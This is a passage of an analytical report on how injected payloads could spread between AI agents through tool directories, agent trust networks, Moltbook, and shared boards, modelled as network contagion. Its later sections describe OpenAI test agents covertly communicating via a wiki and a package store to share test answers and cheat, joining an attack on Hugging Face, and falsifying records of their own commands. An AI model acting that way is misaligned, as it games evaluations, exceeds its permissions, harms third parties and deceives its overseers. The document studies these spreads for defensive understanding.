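Directories could make early leads larger by ranking popular tools first. In a simple model, a share a of all installations goes to existing packages in proportion to how many they already have. The rest go to new packages or to existing ones at random. The number of installations per package then has a power-law tail with exponent

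γ = 1 + 1/a.

The exponent is 2.25 if popularity decides 80% of installations and 3 if it decides 50%. Weaker feedback therefore gives a higher exponent and a thinner tail. Three is the highest exponent at which the threshold vanishes in a large network when nodes can be affected only once. The same reasoning would apply to tools with shared records if new users joined existing workspaces in proportion to the workspaces' size, but a directory usually affects which tool a team chooses, not which workspace it joins.

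No single directory determines which tool is chosen, because a tool that ranks first in one may be absent from another. Guo and colleagues found that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one directory but only 6.9% in four or more. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three directories and found that 862 servers were listed in all three, while one directory had 3,494 that the other two lacked.

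Tools installed by default can reach users without a directory. Stein gives the example of an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared in December 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI added ready-made calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025. A built-in tool gives many users the same tool descriptions and operator, but their calendars remain separate unless they share one or send invitations.

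A model may also tend to pick one tool over equivalent ones. If 1,000 agents chose at random among 20 equivalent tools, each tool would get about 50 agents. If 800 of them ran on a model that always picked the same tool, and the other 200 still chose at random, that tool would get about 810. The search model that Chen and Koudas tested favoured websites it already recommended, so a similar bias with tools is plausible.

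Tang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the way tools are presented matters. They gave models the same tools either as one list or sorted by function. With 50 irrelevant tools added to each task, one model passed 54% of tasks using the single list and 66% using the sorted tools. The test measured task success, so it doesn't show whether models prefer particular brands.

Tools that can relay text are probably the hardest to replace. A user can replace a private unit converter in minutes, though the new one may expect inputs in a different form. Replacing a ticket tracker means moving the old tickets and persuading the whole team to switch at once, so a tracker that becomes a hub is likely to remain one.

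### Substitutes and private servers

Alternatives are easy to find for most tools. Tang and colleagues sorted 953,172 tools into 58,915 groups by what they do. Of these tools, 98.5% shared a group with at least one other, and 74.1% with at least 20. In a sample, 85% of pairs from the same group were comparable, so the grouping somewhat overstates the choice available. Nearly a quarter of the groups contained only one tool, but those tools made up just 1.5% of the total.

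Substitute tools reduce each publisher's reach, since a bad update affects only the agents that use that publisher's package. Substitutes do much less to limit contagion when they all connect to the same service. For example, dividing Gmail users evenly among the 18 tools would not change the email network.

A private server, such as a tracker that only one company's agents can reach, can't pass a payload directly to another company, however many agents use it. Public directories and internet scans mostly miss private servers, so the published counts probably leave out many of the tools with shared records that matter most inside companies.

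The number of servers each agent uses also matters, because an agent with a single MCP server and no other channel can't carry a payload to a second shared resource, just as a caregiver who works on one ward can't carry an infection to another. Guo and colleagues found that 80.9% of the 341 client projects could connect to only one server. But they counted projects in 2025, not users, and a few popular clients may have most of the users. Claude Desktop, for example, can connect to several servers at once.

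### Public agent cards and a trust network

There is less evidence on direct links between agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Public A2A agents therefore appear rare, although a company's internal agents can use the protocol without publishing a card on the open web. The cards also don't show which clients read them or sent tasks, so even a complete collection would identify the agents but not the links between them.

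The Pilot Protocol, a separate network for agents, provides a list of links between agents. Two agents can exchange messages only after both agree to trust each other. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed 626 agents from a February 2026 snapshot. They had 1,567 trust links, excluding links from agents to themselves, for a mean degree of 5.01. The best-connected agent had 39 links.

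Calin, who also created the protocol, reports that a power law with a cutoff and an exponent of about 2.1 fitted the tail best, but considers the network too small to confirm it. The threshold can be estimated without knowing whether that fit is right. An agent with k links is in the middle of k(k − 1)/2 chains of three agents, and Calin gives 13,168 such chains. (The paper calls them open, but its clustering figure matches this count only if closed chains are included.) Doubling the count and dividing by the 3,134 link ends gives the average number of other links held by an agent reached through a link. That average is 8.4, so the threshold is 1/8.4, or about 0.12. A Poisson network with the same mean degree has a threshold of 0.20.

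Clustering raises the estimated threshold. In 38% of the chains, the two outer agents also trusted each other, so the payload might already have reached the third agent directly. Excluding those chains gives about 5.2 onward links and a threshold of 0.19, close to the Poisson value. The real threshold is probably between 0.12 and 0.19. The best-connected agent contributes only about 6% of the sum behind these figures, so they depend much less on one node than the Kiel email estimate does.

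An outbreak could also reach at most 412 of the 626 agents through trust links, because the others were outside the largest connected group. Links often joined agents that had registered at about the same time. Calin reports that most agents found and joined the network without human direction, and interprets the pattern as social. But 401 agents had links to themselves. Calin says automated set-up scripts might explain these self-links, and such scripts could have created some of the other links too.

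Messages on the network are encrypted, so Calin could see which agents were allowed to message each other but not what they sent. An agent with 39 trusted contacts might message all of them every hour or none of them. The threshold of 0.12 to 0.19 applies only if payloads are equally likely to cross every link.

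## Moltbook, a public network of agents

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a forum for agents that works much like Reddit. Agents post in topical communities, comment, reply to comments and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Messages on Moltbook are public, unlike those on the Pilot Protocol, but the data don't show who has read them.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent takes part in Moltbook. The agent typically runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps it working on its user's computer. The user installs a text file with instructions for the agent to add Moltbook to its recurring tasks. The agent then fetches a list of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows them. Usually it checks the feed of posts and perhaps writes a comment or a post.

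### Turning comments into links

Moltbook's interface gives the number of followers each agent has but not who they are, so researchers infer contacts from comments. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, drew a link from each commenter to the post's author. Price and colleagues did the same, as did Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

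Other studies also counted replies to comments, drawing a link from the agent that replies to the agent it answers. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the 6,159 agents active in the first 3.5 days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cover slightly longer periods.

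| Study | Period | Agents in the network | Directed links | Links per agent | Links with one in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 5,981 | 70,145 | 11.7 | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | To 2 February | 17,417 | 161,320 | 9.3 | Low |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To 4 February | 22,021 | 209,504 | 9.5 | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | To 8 February | 14,067 | About 109,000 | 7.8 | 1.0% |
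| *The Moltbook Illusion* | To 10 February | 22,620 | 68,207 | 3.0 | 1.1% |
| Sodano and colleagues | By March | 39,924 | About 576,000 | 14.4 | – |

Different definitions of a link probably explain much of the difference in the last column. When a post's author answers a commenter, studies that count replies record a link in return, but those that count only comments on posts do not.

The 100-comment limit in Price and colleagues' data also hid many of the links to popular authors. They found that the agent eudaemon_0 had received comments from 423 other agents and had commented on the posts of 401. Li, Ma and colleagues counted 1,244 and 2,368 respectively, even though their data end four days earlier. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *MoltGraph* that one of eudaemon_0's posts alone drew comments from 895 agents.

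Other measures vary as much. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports an average degree of 4.164 and a clustering coefficient of 0.109. Holtz gets two clustering coefficients from the same network, 0.043 when calculated over the whole network at once and 0.470 when averaged over agents.

### How heavy the tail is

Agents receive very unequal attention. In Hou and Ji's network, the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming links. They would have received about 16% if links followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, and about 33% if they followed an exponential one. In Sodano and colleagues' network, agents had received comments from 14.43 others on average, but the median was 6 and the maximum 1,031.

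The two exponents reported for Moltbook, 1.70 and 1.53, measure different things. Holtz's 1.70 describes how many posts and comments each agent wrote. An agent that comments 100 times on one author's posts is very active but has only one contact. The 1.53 from Sodano and colleagues describes how many different agents commented on each agent's posts, which is closer to a count of contacts.

Sodano and colleagues fitted that exponent to every value from 1 upwards, not just to the tail. The largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, was about 0.19. Under a power law with this exponent, about 69% of agents would have five or fewer commenters, but the median was 6, so at most half did. About 760 agents would also have more than 1,031 commenters, but none did. Sodano and colleagues conclude that the network is not strictly scale-free.

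If the exponent were below 2, as in the Kiel email data, the mean would keep rising as the network grew because the largest hubs would keep getting larger. If the largest hub grew in proportion to the network, the mean would be about 2.4 times as high in Sodano and colleagues' network of 39,924 agents as in Holtz's network of 5,981. It rose only from 11.7 to 14.4, and the networks of intermediate size had lower means than both. This check is rough because the studies used different periods and definitions.

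A finite sample can't confirm a power law with an infinite mean, because every finite sample has a finite mean. An agent also can't have more commenters than there are agents, yet with an exponent of 1.53 and 39,924 agents, the largest hub would typically have hundreds of millions. The real distribution must therefore fall below the power law at some point, and one sample can't show where that point would be in a larger network.

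Mukherjee and colleagues used the standard procedure for fitting power laws on three networks built from 30 days of data. The exponents ranged from 1.95 to 2.83, but all the p-values were 0.02 or less, well below the 0.1 threshold that Clauset and colleagues use to reject a power law. The lowest exponent came from a network that links agents if they acted on the same post within minutes of each other. This network is a projection, and a projection can have a heavier tail than the groups it comes from. There is therefore good evidence that contacts on Moltbook are very uneven, but poor evidence that they follow a pure power law.

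### Which way a payload would travel

The links in these networks point from commenter to author. A payload in a post would travel the other way, from the author to the agents that read and commented on it. An agent with many incoming links could therefore spread a payload widely, while an agent with many outgoing links would be exposed to many authors.

A payload in a comment could reach the post's author only if the author came back to read it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented, which suggests that authors seldom return, though some may read without replying. The payload could also reach any agent that opens the thread later, but a comment network records that route only if the agent replies to the comment.

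For payloads in posts, let x be the number of an agent's outgoing comment links and y the number of its incoming ones. The average number of agents that a newly affected agent could reach is again ⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩. Li, Ma and colleagues list both counts for the ten agents they rank as most influential. Those ten alone bring the average to about 18, so the threshold is at most about 0.055. If the two counts were unrelated, the average would be 9.5 and the threshold about 0.105.

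Across all agents, the two counts are only weakly correlated (0.21), but eudaemon_0 accounts for 14 of the 18. If that agent can be affected only once, it could cause one large burst of cases but couldn't sustain an outbreak. The figure of 0.055 is therefore weak evidence that a payload with a transmissibility of, say, 0.06 would persist.

### Hubs that come and go

Sodano and colleagues tested how the network holds together by removing agents and measuring the largest connected group that remained:

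| Agents removed | At random | Most incoming links first | Most outgoing links first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20% of agents at random left almost all of the others connected. But removing the 1% with the most outgoing links, about 400 agents, cut off roughly a quarter of the others. The agents that were cut off had probably received comments only from the most prolific commenters.

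The test ignored the direction of links, so it doesn't identify which agents to protect against a payload. An agent that comments often but gets no comments on its own posts might pick up a payload from a post, but it would have no recorded route for passing it on. If direction is ignored, 99.9% of agents belong to one connected group, but the largest group in which every agent can reach every other by following links in their actual direction contains only 33.5%.

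The hubs also change over time. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, built a separate comment network for each day and ranked agents by PageRank, which scores an agent by how much attention it gets from agents that themselves get attention. The top agents' share of the total fell sharply after the first few days, and the leading agents changed from day to day. The method exaggerates this turnover somewhat because it puts the cut-off for leading agents at the largest gap in the ranking, so every day has at least one leader and a small change in scores can move the cut-off.

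This is compatible with the large hubs in the other studies, because a network that accumulates comments over weeks includes hubs from different days. Many agents also soon disappear. Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last visible action. Over a longer period, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the data ended. A payload posted in March could not spread along most of the links from January, and a list of hubs to protect would soon be out of date.

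### Is a comment a contact?

An agent that follows the standard instructions gets posts from the feed before it comments, so a comment is reasonable evidence that the agent read the post. This evidence is weaker for the most active accounts. One account in the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. A program posting that fast could have read many posts first and then submitted its comments in a batch, or it could have sent prepared text without reading anything.

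Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that comments share very few words with the posts they answer. They report an average Jaccard overlap of 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. But short comments tend to score low on this measure. If a comment has 20 different words, the post has 100 and they share four, the overlap is only 3.4%, though the comment may well be a sensible answer.

Reading a post seems to have little effect on what an agent writes later. Li, Li and Zhou compared each agent's 20 posts before a comment with its 20 posts after it. The later posts were no closer in meaning than the earlier ones to the post the agent had commented on, and the result was about the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Ordinary posts on Moltbook therefore appear to have very low transmissibility. However, almost none of those posts were written to change their readers' behaviour, and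 an average near zero could hide a few that did change it.

Counting comments also leaves out agents that read without replying, which may far outnumber those that comment. Over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues covered, agents wrote about 33,000 posts a day, and each post received about five comments. If 10,000 agents checked the feed 48 times a day and received 20 posts each time, the average post would get about 290 views, some of them repeat views by the same agent. A threshold based on comments would miss most of this exposure.

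The feed largely determines which posts agents see. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8% through mentions. Posting a payload often and at busy times could therefore matter more to its spread than having a well-known author.

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to measure exposure directly by recording which posts were in the feed. They made 31 recordings, about ten and a half hours apart on average, so a post could easily appear and disappear between recordings. Posts that several agents had commented or voted on within minutes appeared about 3.4 times as often as similar posts without this burst of activity. A group of accounts might therefore be able to push a payload into more agents' feeds, but posts that were going to be popular anyway would show the same pattern.

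### People, scripts and copies

Some of the accounts were not independent agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time. The security hole that revealed this also let people post as any agent. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion are all listed under one X account. This may be a data error, but if the listing is correct, one owner could control most of the hubs.

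*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate autonomous agents from those that people were steering. It assumes that an autonomous agent posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly and the rest were in between. But irregular timing can also come from a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that lasted to the end of their study, and many of these accounts posted in bursts too fast for a person.

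The main check on this method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular, which the paper takes as a sign that people came back first. But it attributes a high share of regular agents over the next three days to those agents resuming before people did. These explanations conflict, so the 54.8% is a poor estimate of how many agents people were steering.

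The evidence of bulk commenting is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in that study's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When any two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Two of the four are also among the 20 accounts that Price and colleagues rank highest for commenting on popular authors. If a script wrote those comments without reading the posts, some of the busiest nodes in the network could never pick up a payload.

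Bulk accounts can also make a text appear to copy itself. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact duplicates, and that seven texts made up 16.1% of all messages. Either a self-copying payload or a script that reposts the same advertisement could produce these duplicates, and several of the seven texts promoted cryptocurrencies. Near-copies were rare. Language models passing on an idea in their own words would probably have produced more of them, so scripts seem the more likely explanation for most of the duplicates.

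### The file that every agent fetches

These networks all leave out the text that probably reaches the most agents, the file of instructions that every agent with the standard set-up fetches from Moltbook's server. Agents can't edit this file, so it can't relay a payload between them, but it is a common source for all of them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with the agents' behaviour. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the files listed it as an explicit step. When Moltbook redesigned the list of steps at the start of March, daily posts fell by half. Anyone who took over the server could deliver a payload to most active agents within about half an hour, and a list of fewer than ten steps might be enough to make them post it.

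## Message boards that agents made from a wiki and a package store

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately turned a small German wiki and an internal store of software packages into message boards. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, whereas the agents on Moltbook were there to post. Both cases left unusually full records of which agents wrote where.

### The wiki and its record

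The agents on the wiki were taking a timed test. Each had to look up a figure on a public statistics site, wait, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. Agents that were further along wrote down the questions and their answers for others with the same task.

According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), agents began posting lists of links on the German wiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1–2 July.

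Four independent researchers recovered the edits with help from the wiki's operator, including edits to pages a moderator had deleted. The release contains 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages, mostly from the German wiki and the rest from three related ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports two reasons for attributing the edits to OpenAI: the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs linked the edits to cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses.

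The release is an incomplete record of these agents' contacts. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried various venues before and after the period covered by the original report. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers kept finding more sites. Two agents that never met on the wiki may therefore have exchanged text elsewhere.

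### How many agents met on a page

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on any of the 679 pages about test tasks. It left out nearly 1,900 other names, many of which had only posted links to a government data set.

The table shows the number of different author names on each task page. The last column gives the log-log slope between each row and the one above.

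| Names on the page | Share of task pages | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | – |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 1.6 |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 2.1 |

Under a power law, the slope would be constant and the exponent γ would be one more than the slope. Here the implied exponent rises from 2.1 to 3.1, so the tail is broad but bends downwards. The wiki had about five pages with 40 or more names, whereas a power law fitted to the first two rows would predict about 14 and an exponential would predict fewer than one. The final slope is uncertain because the last row has so few pages, but the fit to a pure power law is already poor well before the last row.

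The uneven page sizes still increase contact. Of the cases in which a name wrote on a page for the first time, 26% started a new page, which implies an average of a little under four names per page. But if one of these cases is picked at random, its page has at least seven other names on average, because larger pages account for more of the cases. If page sizes followed a Poisson distribution, the average would be a little under four other names.

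A payload would reach fewer agents than this suggests, because some had left before others arrived. The median name was active for about two hours, while the median page lasted about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it. No agent remembered anything after its run, so one group of agents could pass information to later groups only through the pages. Ending an affected agent's run would have left its text on the pages for the next group.

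### Hubs from a list of recent edits

At the end of the main period, the wiki had 3,769 live pages but only 1,022 links between them, and 88% of pages had no incoming link, so links do not explain why the task pages with the most names had so many. Without a link, an agent could still find a page by guessing its name or checking the wiki's list of recent edits, newest first.

De Marzo and colleagues built a simple model of how agents used this list:

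1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each makes as many edits, on as many pages, as one of the real names did.
2. When an agent moves to a page it has not written on before, there is a 26% chance that it creates the page.
3. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page where that edit was made.
4. Its own edit goes to the top of the list, and the oldest of the 100 drops off.

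A page with ten of the last 100 edits therefore has a 10% chance of being picked in step 3. If an agent picks it and edits it three times, it may then have 13 of the last 100, which would give it a 13% chance of being picked by the next agent. A page that happens to be picked early can become a hub this way, even though no agent in the model prefers popular pages or knows what any page is about.

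The model gives shares of 19%, 8.4%, 2.8% and 0.5% for the four rows of the table, close to the real shares, and the tail of its distribution bends the same way.

The record also supports the model's main assumption. When a name added to an existing page for the first time, that page was among the last 100 edits 89% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues separated the effect of a page's current visibility from that of its past popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, those with ten recent edits were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, a few past authors made a page about 2.3 times as likely to be chosen, but more, up to fifty, did not raise the chance further.

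Shared tasks may also explain part of this pattern. OpenAI's test gave the same task to many agents at about the same time, so they would have wanted the same page at once, which would also produce bursts of edits on it. In the model, a list of recent edits is enough to create hubs of the observed sizes, but the model can't separate the list's contribution to the concentration from that of the shared tasks.

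Anyone trying to limit contact could hide the list or show edits in random order. This would spread agents across more pages if the list creates the hubs, but if shared tasks create them, the agents would probably still look for the same pages.

Hubs that depend on recency are also short-lived. In its busiest week, the wiki received about 77 edits an hour, so an edit stayed among the last 100 for about 80 minutes. At ten edits an hour, it would stay there for ten hours. More of the agents that arrived next could therefore see a payload posted during a quiet period, and a payload that made agents edit the same page repeatedly would keep that page near the top of the recent edits.

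### What agents copied

The wording of agents' edits suggests that they read the wiki pages they wrote on, though the wiki's logs don't record which pages they read. Agents used two labels for the fourth question, "R4" and "#4". When a page contained only "#4", agents adding to it used "R4" just 5% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 such choices of wording or style. When the majority choice on a page differed from the recent majority choice across the wiki, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

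Copying a label takes almost no effort, and these figures include only agents that had already decided to write. A payload has to get an agent to do something it would not otherwise do, so it could spread far less easily. The copying is better evidence that the pages were points of contact between agents than of how easily a payload would spread.

### Meeting without a list

Agents can converge on the same wiki page without a list of pages. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of one model a four-question quiz and a shared wiki with no search, page list or record of recent edits. For each question, half the copies had the answer in their private notes. The other half could see an answer only by typing the exact title of a page where another copy had written it. The instructions prohibited sharing answers.

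The researchers counted how often a copy without the answer read the answer on another copy's page and then gave it. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of cases with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Copies of one model tend to think of the same titles. For Qwen3-8B, 51% of titles restated the question. A copy still had to guess one title, but with more copies writing, at least one of them was more likely to have used that title.

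Success depended more on how often copies posted than on how well their titles matched. With 128 copies, the success rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. When copies of Qwen3-32B had an answer, they posted it in only 3–7% of rounds, compared with 86–96% for two smaller Qwen models.

In large groups, copies of Gemma 3 27B posted more often after reading a page with more notes on it, and a separate experiment confirmed that the longer page was the cause. A busy page can therefore gain writers as well as readers, and this combination lowers a threshold most.

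These results come from small tasks and mostly from open-weight models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki and almost never got answers from it, even without the rule against sharing. Claude Opus 4.6 never got answers from it with the rule in place, but did in 55% of cases without the rule. A shared wiki may therefore create almost no contact between some agents and a great deal between others.

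### The front page

The table of task pages leaves out what was probably the wiki's largest hub. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) reports 2,327 revisions by 342 agent names on one page, almost certainly the front page. If every two agents that edited the same page are linked, this page alone produces 342 × 341 / 2 = 58,311 pairs. The shares in the table imply at least 9,600 pairs for all 679 task pages together, so the front page could produce up to six times as many pairs as all of them combined.

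Many of those 58,311 pairs probably never saw each other's text. The moderator restored the front page at least nine times. If that split the agents into ten equal groups, each seeing only the text from its own period, about 5,700 pairs would remain. Some agents may have edited in several periods or looked at old versions, which would raise the figure.

### A statistical test that went wrong

Murtuza also tested whether agents coordinated their edits by counting how many pairs of edits made to the same page within a day came from two different agents, then comparing that count with the count when the agents' names were shuffled at random.

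The first version of this test selected only pairs of edits already known to come from different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as evidence of coordination. Shuffling the names could only lower the count, because it sometimes put the same name on both edits in a pair. The test therefore returned a p-value of about 0.0005, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles, and would have done so however the agents behaved.

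The corrected test selected pairs of edits without looking at the names. It covered 606 agents with at least five edits and left out eight general pages, including the front page, because including them raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. In 88.6% of the pairs, the two edits came from different agents. That share was significantly lower than shuffling produced, so agents followed their own edits more often than chance would predict. Murtuza attributes this mainly to agents building long lists of links in a single session.

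This result is weak evidence against contact. If two agents each make five edits in a row to one page, only 25 of the 45 pairs of edits come from different agents, even if each agent reads everything the other writes. The test also had little chance of detecting coordination, because with 606 equally active agents, shuffling would make about 99.8% of pairs come from different agents, and the real figure could hardly be higher.

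Murtuza first searched the text of the edits for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 revisions that looked like communication. After reading samples, Murtuza searched for terms the agents used, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", and found 4,320 such revisions, 31.6% of the total. Of these, 73% came directly after another agent's edit to the same page within a day, compared with 62% of all revisions.

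The agents clearly wrote messages for one another, often on pages that others had just used, but this doesn't prove that any later agents read them. Counting usernames could also overstate the number of visitors to a page, because an agent could change its name, or understate it, because several agents sometimes used the same generic name.

### The package-store board

The second case has much better evidence of which agents read which messages. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same package store. Some found that they could leave messages there, and many of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

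METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week that ended on 13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warn that these agents made mistakes.

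About 1,200 agents used the main board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined when OpenAI started new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

This growth doesn't look much like the start of an epidemic. The board gained 53 writers in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three. Agents on the board had no obvious way to reach agents that had never opened it. Newcomers usually found it while searching the package store for ways to cheat, often because their task was impossible. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% of them used the board.

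Agents that did use the board could respond very quickly. On 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted instructions for getting in the same way. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents took part in total.

That figure is not a valid estimate of transmissibility, because most of the agents already wanted to know how the test was scored and hoped to find out at Hugging Face. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found this motive in 97 and a direct assignment from another agent in only 25. Many agents may also have read the same few announcements, which would be common-source exposure.

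Another idea on the same board spread much less widely. On 9 July, an agent posted a method for falsifying the record of its own commands. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had used a method of this kind, and METR eventually found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. A few agents had discovered similar methods independently. The same contacts can therefore spread an idea to nearly all agents or only a small minority, depending on what it offers them and how much effort or risk is involved in trying it.

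### A low threshold without a heavy tail

All 1,200 agents had access to the same board. If any agent could read any message, each would have 1,199 possible contacts. The network would be fully connected, but its degree distribution would have no tail because every agent would have the same number of contacts.

Treating each pair as an independent link gives a threshold of 1/1,198, or about 0.0008. This is less than a twentieth of the 0.018 estimated for the Kiel email network, whose degree distribution had a broad tail. Uneven contacts lower the threshold for a given mean degree, but a high enough mean degree makes the threshold low even when contacts are evenly spread.

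It is better to count each message on this board as a separate resource, because agents read different messages at different times. If the whole board counts as one resource and each agent uses nothing else, the formula for agents and resources gives a branching number of zero, since it does not count repeat copies on the same board.

If each affected agent posts one message, the branching number is r × q, where r is the number of readers and q is the chance that a reader becomes affected and posts a copy. The same formula applies to a document in a retrieval store, and it assumes that each copy reaches agents that have not read the payload before. If all 1,199 other agents read every message, the threshold for q is about 0.08%. If each message has 50 readers, it is 2%. A single message with one reader can't sustain an outbreak, but if each affected agent writes to 50 separate mailboxes,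 the threshold is again 2%.

The real number of readers per message was certainly below 1,199. Less than a day after the board's first message, an agent noted that the top-level list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, which is several million tokens. No agent could read that much on each visit. The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so agents began their messages with "zz" to place them ahead of the store's other entries. As on the wiki, list order helped determine what agents saw.

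Agents also divided the board because the list was long. On 10 July, one agent created a separate inbox and asked others to write to it there. Another agent working on the same task soon had one too, and the practice spread. In one case that METR traced through the transcripts, an agent opened another's inbox, reasoned that a shorter list would be easier to read, and created its own, which eventually held 124 entries. Agents made 19,504 posts using mailboxes in the week that METR studied.

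Equal access also didn't lead to equal influence. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received assignments from it, directly or through others. A record of permissions would show 1,200 identical nodes and would not reveal this hub. Protecting that agent would probably have slowed the work it organised, but every other agent could still have posted a payload where all the agents could see it.

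A board started about five hours before the main one never became nearly as popular. METR does not explain why. The difference could be due to chance, since agents that found a busy board had more reason to stay and post there.

OpenAI ran the agents in both cases, and about 95% of those in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one internal research model. The agents had similar tasks, could interpret one another's terse messages and often tried to help. Agents with different owners and models might find the same board and ignore it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, groups that mixed Qwen3-8B with Gemma 3 27B shared fewer answers than the average for single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mixed group, because the two models tended to choose different page titles. A resource open to everyone could therefore contain several groups with little contact between them.

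## Several channels at once

An agent that reads a payload on a message board may also have a mailbox, shared documents and tools, and it can pass the payload on through any of them. A multiplex network represents this as one set of agents joined by several layers of links, with one layer for each kind of link, such as mail, documents, tool records and direct messages. A company could test each layer separately, find that a payload dies out in every one, and still have an outbreak because the payload can move between layers.

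### The two-layer threshold

The two layers are mail and documents. An agent can reach k_m agents by mail and k_d through documents, with transmissibilities T_m and T_d. Documents are projected onto direct links between agents. This projection has the usual faults, but it keeps the mathematics short.

Mail tends to bring a payload to agents with many mail contacts, and its arrival uses up one mail link but no document link. The calculation therefore counts cases separately according to how the payload arrived:

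| The payload arrived through | Further cases by mail | Further cases through documents |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | A = T_m⟨k_m(k_m − 1)⟩/⟨k_m⟩ | B = T_d⟨k_m k_d⟩/⟨k_m⟩ |
| Documents | C = T_m⟨k_m k_d⟩/⟨k_d⟩ | D = T_d⟨k_d(k_d − 1)⟩/⟨k_d⟩ |

These four numbers form a 2×2 matrix that turns one generation of cases into the next. After a few generations the mix of mail and document cases settles down, and the total then grows by the same factor each time. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue,

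Λ = [A + D + √((A − D)² + 4BC)] / 2,

and a large outbreak is possible when it exceeds 1. Hackett, Cellai and colleagues (2015), in *Bond Percolation on Multiplex Networks*, derive this condition for any number of layers with a single transmissibility. Yağan, Qian and colleagues (2011), in *Conjoining Speeds up Information Diffusion in Overlaying Social-Physical Networks*, allow a different one in each of two layers. Both assume random wiring within each layer.

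If A and D are both below 1, the payload dies out in either layer alone, and the condition becomes BC > (1 − A)(1 − D). B measures crossing from mail to documents and C measures crossing back, so the payload survives only if it keeps crossing in both directions.

In the simplest case, both layers are Poisson and independent of each other, with branching numbers of 0.7 and 0.6. Every affected agent then causes on average 0.7 further cases by mail and 0.6 through documents, however the payload reached it, so Λ is 1.3. An outbreak from one random agent has a 42% chance of taking off, and if it does, it reaches about 42% of agents.

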